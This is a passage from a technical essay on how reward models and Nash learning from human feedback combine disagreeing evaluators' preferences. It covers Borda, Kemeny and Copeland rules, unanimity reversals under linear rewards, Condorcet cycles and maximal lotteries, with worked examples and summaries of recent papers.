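Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts four of the fifteen choices, because two evaluators prefer B to A and two prefer C to A. The ranking B, A, C contradicts five, so Kemeny's rule also puts A first.

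The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the wrong order, while the Soft Kemeny loss never exceeds 1. When $\tau$ is very small, the Soft Kemeny loss is close to 1 for every wrong order and close to 0 for every right one, so its sum roughly counts the comparisons that the model contradicts. An and colleagues prove that the ranking that minimizes this sum approaches Kemeny's as $\tau$ shrinks. But the loss is almost flat where the model is confidently wrong, so training may fail to correct the worst errors.

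The case for the Soft Copeland loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, it ranks the majority's choice higher, but the Bradley–Terry loss does that too. They also show that a score based on the same formula approaches Copeland's count when the rewards are already fixed. Neither result establishes which ranking the loss produces when fitted to many pairs at once. When $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are small, the loss mostly counts the comparisons that the ranking contradicts, so its minimum should follow Kemeny's rule. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules agree on the winner whenever one answer beats every other by majority, as A does here, but they can differ when the majorities form a cycle.

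An and colleagues tested the three losses on simulated comparisons of five, seven or nine options. The Bradley–Terry loss often missed an option that beat each of the others by majority, particularly when the simulated evaluators had different utilities. The Soft Kemeny loss always found it, and the Soft Copeland loss found it when the majorities were clear. Each option's score was fitted as a separate parameter, so the tests don't show how the losses would work in a large reward model.

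Halpern and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many prominent developers convert votes into majority labels and treat the rest of the information as noise. Their examples include OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising texts and Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, which are better evidence of how these methods began than of how developers train models now. Developers also use other signals alongside human comparisons, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model compares answers according to written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to combine people's views into those principles and decide what to do when the principles conflict.

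## When the reward can depend only on certain features of an answer

The link between pooled comparisons and Borda's rule assumes that a reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. A real reward model can't, because it also has to score texts that no evaluator has seen, so it computes all its scores from the same parameters. Changing those parameters to raise one answer's score usually changes other scores too. As a result, the fitted reward can rank an answer below one that every evaluator likes less, which Borda's rule never does.

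The simplest case is a linear reward. Each answer $y$ has a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(y).$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same for all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe one way to build such a reward model. The developer removes the last layer of a trained language model, uses that layer's inputs as features, and fits only the weights.

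A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the reward either rises or falls as the feature increases, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that $d$ features are enough to rank $d+1$ answers in any order, barring coincidences such as three answers on one line. A model with a thousand features can therefore rank a handful of answers to one prompt in any order. The restriction still matters because the same weights have to work for every other prompt.

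### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, use the term linear social choice for the problem of combining evaluators' rankings into one that a linear reward can produce. They assume that each evaluator's own ranking also comes from some linear reward. The developer chooses $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x \neq y} n_{x \succ y}\; \ell\big(r(y) - r(x)\big),$$

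where $n_{x \succ y}$ is the number of evaluators who prefer $x$ to $y$. With $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^t)$ this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

The theorem covers every loss $\ell$ that takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The hinge and exponential losses also meet these conditions. For any such loss, there are answers and evaluators for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. The developer in the theorem has everyone's complete ranking, so missing data can't be the cause.

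The original proof uses six answers, but four are enough. Suppose we add a fourth answer, F, to the running example, and the reward can depend only on an answer's length and friendliness. All five evaluators like friendliness, but they disagree about length. Utility is 20 times the length plus the friendliness for evaluators 1, 2 and 3, and −20 times the length plus the friendliness for evaluators 4 and 5. All five rank A, B and C as before.

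| Answer | Length in hundreds of words | Friendliness | Utility for evaluators 1–3 | Utility for evaluators 4–5 | Fitted reward, with C at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 220 | −220 | 0.461 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 210 | −190 | 0.355 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 21 | −19 | −0.006 |

B and C are equally long and B is friendlier, so everyone prefers B to C. But the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.046 and friendliness a weight of −0.006, so it ranks C above B.

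The negative weight on friendliness comes mainly from the comparison of A with F. Three of the five evaluators prefer A, but A is only a hundred words longer, so the best fit with no weight on friendliness would predict a vote of 51 percent for A instead of 60. The model can get closer to 60 only by lowering F's reward relative to A's, and F's most distinctive feature is its friendliness. The comparison of B with C favors a higher weight, but it has less effect because those two answers differ by one point of friendliness, while A and F differ by ten. At a weight of zero, the loss term for A and F has a slope of 0.89 in favor of lowering the weight. The term for B and C has a slope of 0.50 in favor of raising it, and the other comparisons add only 0.07 in that direction.

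A gap of 0.006 means the model predicts a nearly even split between B and C. The gap grows with the number of disputed comparisons. If the data contain five versions each of A and F, there are 25 comparisons of an A with an F for every comparison of B with C, and the weight on friendliness falls to −0.028. The reward model then applies this weight to every answer it scores, including answers to other prompts.

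*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure as competition between comparisons for influence over weights of limited size. When evaluators disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two rewards leads to a high loss, because the model is then confidently wrong about the minority's judgments. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can get. A comparison influences the weights more if many others point in the same direction, or if its two answers have very different features. A unanimous comparison between two similar answers can therefore easily be overridden. This wouldn't happen with A, B and C alone, because two features are enough to give those three answers any scores.

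### Following the majority

The same fit also fails a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. This condition applies when one ranking orders every pair of answers as a majority of evaluators would, and some linear reward can produce that ranking. The rule must then return it. In the example, that ranking is A, F, B, C, which is the ranking of evaluators 1, 2 and 3. Ge and colleagues prove that every loss covered by their theorem violates this condition in some cases.

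A developer can satisfy this requirement by fitting the reward to majority labels instead of individual votes. This works for any nondecreasing loss that takes a value below $\ell(0)$. But the fitted reward can still reverse a unanimous preference, and so can any other rule that produces a linear reward from majority labels alone. If no linear reward agrees with all the majorities, such a rule has to go against at least one of them, and that one may be unanimous because the labels don't show which majorities are.

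Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that uses both kinds of information. It builds on Copeland's rule:

1. Find all the pairs on which the evaluators are unanimous. From now on, consider only linear rewards that order these pairs correctly.
2. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority.
3. Among the answers that some permitted reward ranks first, give first place to the one with the most wins.
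4. Keep that choice, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end of the ranking.

To check whether an answer can take a given place, the developer looks for weights that satisfy inequalities of the form $r(x) \ge r(y) + 1$. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. For $m$ answers, the whole procedure involves solving at most on the order of $m^2$ such programs. In the example, A wins three contests, F two, B one and C none, and the weights 20 and 1 produce that order.

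The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if most evaluators do, and an answer in first place stays there if an evaluator moves it up in their ranking. But the rule may produce the same ranking for two separate groups of evaluators and a different one when the groups are combined. A linear version of Kemeny's rule avoids this problem, but it can violate unanimity.

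The procedure also leaves the gaps between the rewards largely arbitrary, because it finds an order and then accepts any weights that produce it. Those gaps matter for training with the penalty. The procedure also assumes that each evaluator's ranking comes from a linear reward. Without that assumption, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, there may be no linear reward that agrees with the evaluators on every pair they rank unanimously, and then the rule returns nothing.

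It isn't obvious that developers should want pairwise majority consistency. In the example, the rule adopts the ranking of evaluators 1, 2 and 3 in full. If one of them changed sides, the rule would switch to B, C, F, A. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that in many applications a compromise between the two groups would be better than such a jump.

### More flexible rewards and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function doesn't remove the problem in general. They consider rewards that are polynomials in the features, of degree at most a fixed $k$, and losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero. For every $k$ there is an example with two features, three evaluators and $k(k+1)+2$ answers in which the fitted polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. This is 4 answers for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic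 one and 112 for degree ten.

The construction starts with two answers in the same position. There are enough other answers that only one polynomial of degree $k$ gives all of them their best scores, and they are positioned so that, near the pair, this polynomial decreases in a direction that all the evaluators like. If one answer in the pair then moves a tiny distance in that direction, the best polynomial hardly changes, so the answer's reward goes down.

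Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks. These have one hidden layer, of any fixed width from two upwards, and parameters of limited size. The number of answers in the example grows with the cube of the width. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

These theorems assume that the developer fixes the kind of reward before the answers are chosen. If the answers are fixed first and all have different features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each answer any score. The Bradley–Terry fit then follows Borda's rule again and respects unanimity. So the theorems don't show that a large model fitted to a particular dataset will fail.

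Hollender and Kraiczy also consider comparisons that point equally often in every direction of the feature space, with the two answers always the same distance apart. If at least two evaluators have weights pointing in different directions, a linear reward fitted to these comparisons respects every unanimous preference, even for pairs that nobody compared. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

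This follows from the symmetry of such even data. For weights $\theta$ of a given length, an evaluator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and that evaluator's own weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If $\theta$ reverses a preference that everyone shares, turning it far enough towards the direction they all prefer reduces its angle to every evaluator's weights. This lowers every evaluator's contribution to the loss, so the original $\theta$ wasn't the best fit.

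The Bradley–Terry fit can fail even when the comparisons are spread evenly across directions, if the distances between answers vary with direction. A developer can equalise the distances by dividing each difference in features by its length, but may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to even out the directions. Whether the directions are even also depends on how the developer scales the features. Measuring an answer's length in tens of words instead of hundreds changes all the angles in the example, but doesn't change the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether a feature space has any natural scale for this purpose.

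### Features and visible disagreement

Features also determine which disagreements a reward model can represent. If the model in the example sees only length, B and C must get the same reward, and the preference that everyone shares disappears. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this kind of loss from the loss due to disagreement. Let $p$ be the true share of evaluators who prefer $x$ to $y$, and let $\tilde p$ be the average share over all pairs of answers that have the same features as $x$ and $y$. The amount by which the Bradley–Terry loss exceeds its lowest conceivable value is then

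$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r(x)-r(y))\big)\big].$$

The first term measures what the features leave out, and the second measures how badly a single list of scores fits the preferences the features capture. If all answers have the same features, the second term can be zero because there are no captured preferences to fit. If every answer has different features, the first term is zero and any remaining loss comes from the second.

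Dong and colleagues assume that each new feature adds distinctions without removing any. Under this assumption, a lower bound on the first term falls as features are added, and a lower bound on the second rises because more of the evaluators' conflicting preferences become visible. In experiments with simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

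This is weak evidence that reward models should have fewer features. If a larger set of features makes all the distinctions of a smaller one, a model with a flexible enough final layer can ignore the additions and reproduce any reward it could give before, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. If the total did rise in the experiments, the cause must be imperfect fitting or feature sets that break the assumption. The division into two terms is still a useful warning that people may appear to disagree little only because the reward model's features hide their disagreement.

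Dong and colleagues also study systems that learn the features and the reward together over several rounds, where each round's reward shifts the answers that enter the next. Neither source of loss has to shrink between rounds, and the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. The settling condition is unsurprising because their model has no penalty for leaving the starting policy, so as long as two answers have different rewards, each round moves more probability to the one with the higher reward.

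### Training steps that lower the preferred answer

Shared parameters can also cause a training step based on the judgment "$x$ is better than $y$" to make $x$ less likely. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, tested for this on six of Meta's Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation and the UltraFeedback dataset. They compared the two answers' scores before and after each step, and found that the preferred answer's score sometimes fell and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

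A linear reward shows how this can happen. Suppose the preferred answer has features (1, 1) and the rejected one (2, 2). A training step moves the weights in the direction of the difference, (−1, −1). If each weight falls by 0.1, the preferred answer's score falls by 0.2 and the rejected answer's by 0.4. The gap between them has moved the right way, but both answers are worse off compared with other answers. For a small step in any smooth model, the two changes are proportional to

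$$\begin{aligned} \text{change in } r(x)-r(y) &\;\propto\; \|\nabla r(x)-\nabla r(y)\|^2,\\ \text{change in } r(x) &\;\propto\; \|\nabla r(x)\|^2 - \nabla r(x)\cdot\nabla r(y), \end{aligned}$$

where $\nabla r(x)$ lists how fast the score of $x$ changes with each parameter. The first quantity is never negative. The second is negative when the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways and the rejected one depends on them more strongly. If both answers become less likely in a language model, the lost probability goes to other answers, which evaluators may never have seen.

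Bareilles and colleagues also prove that, starting from a well-defined minimum of the loss, adding a judgment in favour of $x$ over $y$ with a very small weight never lowers $x$'s score relative to $y$'s once training has finished. For linear rewards with a suitable penalty on the parameters, this holds for additions of any size. If each answer's score can vary independently, $x$'s score also never falls relative to any third answer's. It can fall when answers share parameters, so evaluators may have a reason not to report a preference honestly.

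The result about gaps suggests that we can repair reversed unanimous preferences by giving those comparisons more weight. In the example with A, F, B and C, counting the comparison of B with C twice is enough to make the weight on friendliness positive. In general, suppose some linear reward gets all the unanimous pairs right. If we scale it up enough, its loss on those pairs is almost zero, while any reward that reverses one of them has a loss of at least $\log 2$ on that pair. When the unanimous pairs have a large enough weight, this extra loss exceeds any reduction in loss that a reversal could bring on the disputed pairs. But a large weight also makes the reward depend heavily on the answers that happen to be in the unanimous pairs.

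### How often it happens

The theorems describe worst cases, with features chosen to make the fit fail. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often linear rewards fail on real judgments. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Five people had ranked four statements on each question. In each trial, they drew 500 questions and described each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features from an unmodified general-purpose text model.

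The researchers compared the Bradley–Terry fit with a method of their own, which gives each answer $y$ a separate correction $\varepsilon_y$, so that the reward is $\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle + \varepsilon_y$. A linear program finds weights and the smallest possible corrections that order all unanimous and majority pairs correctly. If the majorities form a cycle, it drops some of the majority pairs. Because a new answer has no correction, a second version also penalises pairs that the weights alone order wrongly. They then counted the pairs that each method's weights alone reversed.

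| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Linear program | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Linear program with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The failure does occur with real data, but the Bradley–Terry fit reversed only about one unanimous pair in 45. The three rates in its row imply that roughly a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so these reversals affected about 0.6 percent of all pairs. That is probably small compared with how often evaluators contradict themselves. The much higher rate for other majority pairs isn't due only to the limited features, because Borda's rule goes against some majorities even when every answer's score can be set freely.

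The advantage of the linear programs is harder to judge, because the rates are for the same pairs that the programs had to order correctly. Four statements on one question have only three independent feature differences, so 500 questions have 1,500, and the programs had 768 weights to fit them. The programs may do much worse on new statements.

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the final layer. A large model can probably then score its training answers almost without constraint, so reversals of unanimous preferences should be rarer on those answers than in this experiment. Reversals could still occur on new answers, where the model depends entirely on what it has learned from other answers. None of these studies measured how often a reward model with trained features makes such reversals on new answers.

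Unanimous agreement becomes rarer as the number of evaluators grows. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the theory with written principles as the voters, as in methods such as Constitutional AI. With only two or three principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, one answer will often be better than another by all of them. If the reward reverses that ranking, the model gets a higher reward for an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

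## Majority comparisons: when they give a ranking and when they go in a circle

A majority of evaluators can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, even though each evaluator has a consistent ranking. This would happen in the running example if evaluator 3 alone moved C from last place to first, and so ranked the answers C, A, B. Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 would still prefer A to B, evaluators 1, 2, 4 and 5 would still prefer B to C, and evaluators 3, 4 and 5 would now prefer C to A.

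Three evaluators are enough for such a circle:

| Evaluator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because X would have to score higher than itself.

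*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair. It also shows that any cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves, so a developer only has to check sets of three. But training may not find a reward that agrees with the majorities. The original running example has no cycle, and the Bradley–Terry fit still puts B above A.

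### Orderly disagreement

The best-known condition under which majorities never form a cycle is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Suppose the answers to a prompt differ only in length. Evaluators are single-peaked if each has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it on either side. Their favourite lengths may be completely different.

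Suppose an odd number of such evaluators have strict rankings and are ordered from the shortest favourite answer to the longest. The middle evaluator's favourite beats every longer answer, because that evaluator and everyone before them in the order prefer it, and together they are a majority. It likewise beats every shorter answer, so it is a Condorcet winner. The same argument shows that among any three answers, one beats the other two. No three answers can therefore form a cycle, so the majorities give a complete ranking.

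The running example is single-peaked if we put the answers along a line in the order A, B, C. Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 like A most and like answers less the closer they are to C. Evaluators 4 and 5 like B most. The middle evaluator's favourite is A, which beats B and C.

In 1966 Amartya Sen found a weaker condition, value restriction. It requires that any three answers include one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked evaluators satisfy this because nobody ranks the answer in the middle of the line last. The condition also holds when one of the three answers is divisive and everyone ranks it either first or last.

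The proof uses the fact that any two majorities share a member. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Someone belongs to both of the first two majorities and so ranks the answers X, Y, Z. By the same argument, someone ranks them Y, Z, X and someone ranks them Z, X, Y. Between them, these three people put each answer in each position, which value restriction forbids.

These conditions allow far more disagreement than comonotonicity does, since single-peaked evaluators can have opposite rankings. With ten answers on a line, 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked. The developer still needs only orderings, but the choice of rule now matters. In the running example, majority comparisons and Borda's rule give different winners.

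### Answers that differ in several respects

Answers to most prompts differ in more than one way, so there may be no line on which everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose one evaluator cares most about accuracy, another about brevity and a third about friendliness. X is the most accurate answer, followed by Y and then Z. Y is the shortest, followed by Z and then X. Z is the friendliest, followed by X and then Y. This produces the cycle in the table, although all three evaluators have sensible standards and agree on the facts.

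When answers differ on two features, there is usually no Condorcet winner. Suppose each answer is a point on a map of length and friendliness, and each of three evaluators prefers answers closer to their own ideal point. If the three ideal points form a triangle, no answer can lie on all three lines through its sides. Moving an answer straight towards a line it isn't on brings it closer to every point on that line, including two evaluators' ideal points, so at least two of the three evaluators prefer the new answer. If the model can write an answer for every point on the map, every answer therefore loses to some other answer. A small sample of answers may still contain a winner.

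### How often cycles occur

If three evaluators rank three answers at random, majority comparisons form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6 percent. Liu and colleagues get a similar figure, about 6 percent, when they divide a large population at random among the six possible rankings.

With more answers, cycles become almost certain under such assumptions. If three evaluators rank 300 answers at random, and the answers are divided into 100 separate groups of three, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the others. The chance that no group has a cycle is therefore 0.3 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of answers, even if some answers tend to rank higher than others. In their model, each answer has a positive weight within fixed limits. An evaluator draws a first-place answer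 with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on.

A cycle among some of the answers doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. For example, three answers can form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them. But Condorcet winners become rare as the number of answers grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that one exists is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers if there are three evaluators, and falls somewhat faster if there are more.

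In this model, cycles appear because a small panel of evaluators is a noisy sample. The chance that a random evaluator prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights (the Bradley–Terry formula), so the whole population's majorities have no cycles. If the number of answers is fixed and their weights differ, cycles disappear as the developer adds evaluators. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust majorities in small panels, but it doesn't show that people's preferences about answers are usually cyclic, and it is much weaker evidence that no reward model could represent a whole population's majorities. Liu and colleagues cite only one study of real cycles, from 2001.

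In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) add that a developer may not need a single winner. For example, many summaries of the French Revolution are about equally good. Majorities may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, while preferring all of them to every bad summary. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. It always exists, and any answer from it may be good enough.

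### Maximal lotteries

One way to deal with a cycle is to choose a probability distribution over answers. Let the margin $M(x,y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)$ be the share of evaluators who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; y \sim q}\,[M(x,y)] \ge 0.$$

There is a probability distribution $p$ over answers such that, for any other distribution $q$, if we draw one answer from each, the evaluators on average prefer the one from $p$ at least as often as the one from $q$. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists, and a linear program can find it. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), there is exactly one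 if the number of evaluators is odd and their rankings are strict.

Suppose $a$ beats $b$ by a margin of 0.1, $b$ beats $c$ by 0.2, and $c$ beats $a$ by 0.3. It is enough to check the lottery against each single answer:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{against } a:&\quad -0.1\,p_b + 0.3\,p_c \ge 0\\ \text{against } b:&\quad \phantom{-}0.1\,p_a - 0.2\,p_c \ge 0\\ \text{against } c:&\quad -0.3\,p_a + 0.2\,p_b \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

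The first line implies that $p_b$ is at most $3p_c$. The second implies that $p_a$ is at least $2p_c$, and the third that $p_b$ is at least $1.5p_a$ and therefore at least $3p_c$. So $p_b = 3p_c$ and $p_a = 2p_c$, which gives probabilities of 1/3 for $a$, 1/2 for $b$ and 1/6 for $c$.

In a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here $c$ has the largest victory but gets the lowest probability, because if it got more, the lottery would lose to $b$, which beats $c$. In the version of the running example where evaluator 3 ranks C first, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.6 and C beats A by 0.2, so A gets probability 0.6 and B and C get 0.2 each.

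In the original running example, A is the Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 1, because any lottery that sometimes chose B or C would lose to A. Evaluators 4 and 5 therefore always get the answer they like least.

### Properties of the lottery

Maximal lotteries avoid several of the problems with pooled reward models. In the running example, removing C changes the winner under Borda's rule, but a maximal lottery gives A all the probability with or without C. Paraphrases don't matter either if all versions of an answer compare in the same way with every other answer, since the versions then share the probability that the single answer had. A lottery that is maximal for two separate groups of evaluators is also maximal for the combined group. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) uses these last two properties to characterise maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social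 Choice Revisited* (2026) cites a 1978 theorem that no voting rule without chance can always choose the Condorcet winner and also keep a choice that separate groups agree on.

The protection against paraphrases covers only exact equivalents. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how close the copy is. Suppose X narrowly beats Y, and the developer adds a slightly better version of Y. If the new version narrowly beats both, it takes all the probability from X.

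A gain in support can also lower an answer's probability. If the margin of $a$ over $b$ in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the probability of $a$ falls from 33 to 29 percent. The probability of $c$ rises, because it depends on that margin.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only way to meet Arrow's conditions with a probabilistic rule, citing a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. The theorem requires collective preferences over lotteries to satisfy versions of unanimity and independence, and to treat everyone alike. But it avoids Arrow's impossibility result partly because these preferences need not be transitive. It also makes the strong assumption that an evaluator's ranking of the answers determines all their preferences between lotteries, so that they prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better answer.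 Someone who ranks A, B, C would have to be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, however much they liked B. The theorem doesn't cover evaluators who follow expected utility and feel strongly about some answers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't list every possible answer and solve a linear program. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a language model towards the same target. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. A preference model can represent cycles, and with unlimited data, its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on which other answers the developer sampled.

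The method treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its answer. The developer looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can do better by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

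As in other methods, a penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy. The payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the earlier objective. The game now has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{P(x \succ \pi^*)/\tau}.$$

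This is the formula for training with a reward, except that an answer's reward is the share of the vote it wins against the policy's own answers. The table shows the equilibrium for the running example when the base policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

| Strength of the penalty, $\tau$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
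| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a strong penalty, B comes first, as it does under Borda's rule, because the policy stays close to the base and each answer is compared with nearly the same mixture as in the pooled comparisons. A overtakes B once the policy gives C a probability below a fifth, the same threshold as before. A developer who uses Nash learning with a strong penalty may therefore not get the majority's choice. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) likewise warns that the guarantees of maximal lotteries don't hold under every kind of penalty.

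### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

The obvious way to train is to let the policy play against itself and make winning answers more likely, but this can go round in circles when the majority preferences form a cycle. When the policy mostly writes $a$, training moves it towards $c$, then $b$, then back to $a$. The average of all its past versions approaches the equilibrium, but keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

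Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a blend of the current policy $\pi_t$ and the base policy. With a step size $\eta$, each round does the following:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{opponent:}\quad & \tilde\pi_t(x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(x)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(x)^{\eta\tau}\\ \text{new policy:}\quad & \pi_{t+1}(x) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(x)\, e^{\eta P(x \succ \tilde\pi_t)} \end{aligned}$$

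If the algorithm can set each answer's probability separately, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium. After $T$ rounds with suitable step sizes, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty $\tau$ gets smaller. Ensuring a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds when $\tau$ is 0.1 and about 800,000 when $\tau$ is 0.01.

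Later papers try to remove this dependence on the penalty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) solves a series of games with stronger penalties that keep each policy near the previous one. Its latest policy converges no matter how weak the original penalty is. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that another algorithm eventually approaches the equilibrium of the game without a penalty at an exponential rate. But their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability. This requirement excludes any prompt with a Condorcet winner, and in practice any prompt to which a model could write a terrible answer.

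These results take the preferences as given or easy to sample. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), there is still little theory on learning them from new comparisons during training. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) points out a more basic requirement. To keep the policy within the Smith set, the preference model must give consistent probabilities when the two answers swap places. If it gives one answer a 70 percent chance of being preferred, it must give the other 30 percent. Several models in use don't guarantee this.

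### Experiments with Nash learning

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of online posts, with Google's language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version gave the base policy a weight of one eighth in the opponent's blend. Its summaries won 59.8 percent of comparisons with those of a reward-trained policy, compared with 48.9 percent for ordinary self-play and 14.8 percent for training only against the base policy.

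*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still cites the 59.8 percent as the method's result, but this figure is weak evidence that the method is better. Weights of one quarter and three eighths gave 51.9 and 56.1 percent, so the differences between settings are about as large as the advantage. The two approaches also used different learned models, which may not have been equally good. Munos and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how to implement the method, not to show that it was superior.

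Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the voting theory more directly by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. Three fifths of their simulated people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and two fifths ranked them red, green, blue. This is the running example with blue as A, red as B and green as C. As the theory predicts, the policy trained with a reward model almost always answered red, and the one trained by self-play almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both policies chose blue. When the majority preferences formed a three-way cycle, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-model policy settled on a single colour.

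The test was easy for self-play because the program looked up the preference for each pair in the data instead of learning it. The researchers also spread a tenth of the training samples evenly over the three colours. With real prompts, a policy may never generate the answer that would have won.

Despite its title, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tests training on one model's scores. It reimplements Direct Nash Optimization, a method from 2024. In each of three rounds, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores them along with an answer of its own. The policy then trains on pairs whose scores are far apart. Over the three rounds, after a correction for length, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for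 Mistral 7B.

The gains are large, but GPT-4o was also the judge in these comparisons, and each result comes from a single run. More importantly for aggregation, the practical method gives each answer one score. Scores always form a ranking, so the training data for a prompt can't contain a cycle within a round. The experiment is evidence that repeated training on fresh answers works well, but it isn't much evidence about how to combine the evaluations of people who disagree.

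### Objections to drawing answers at random

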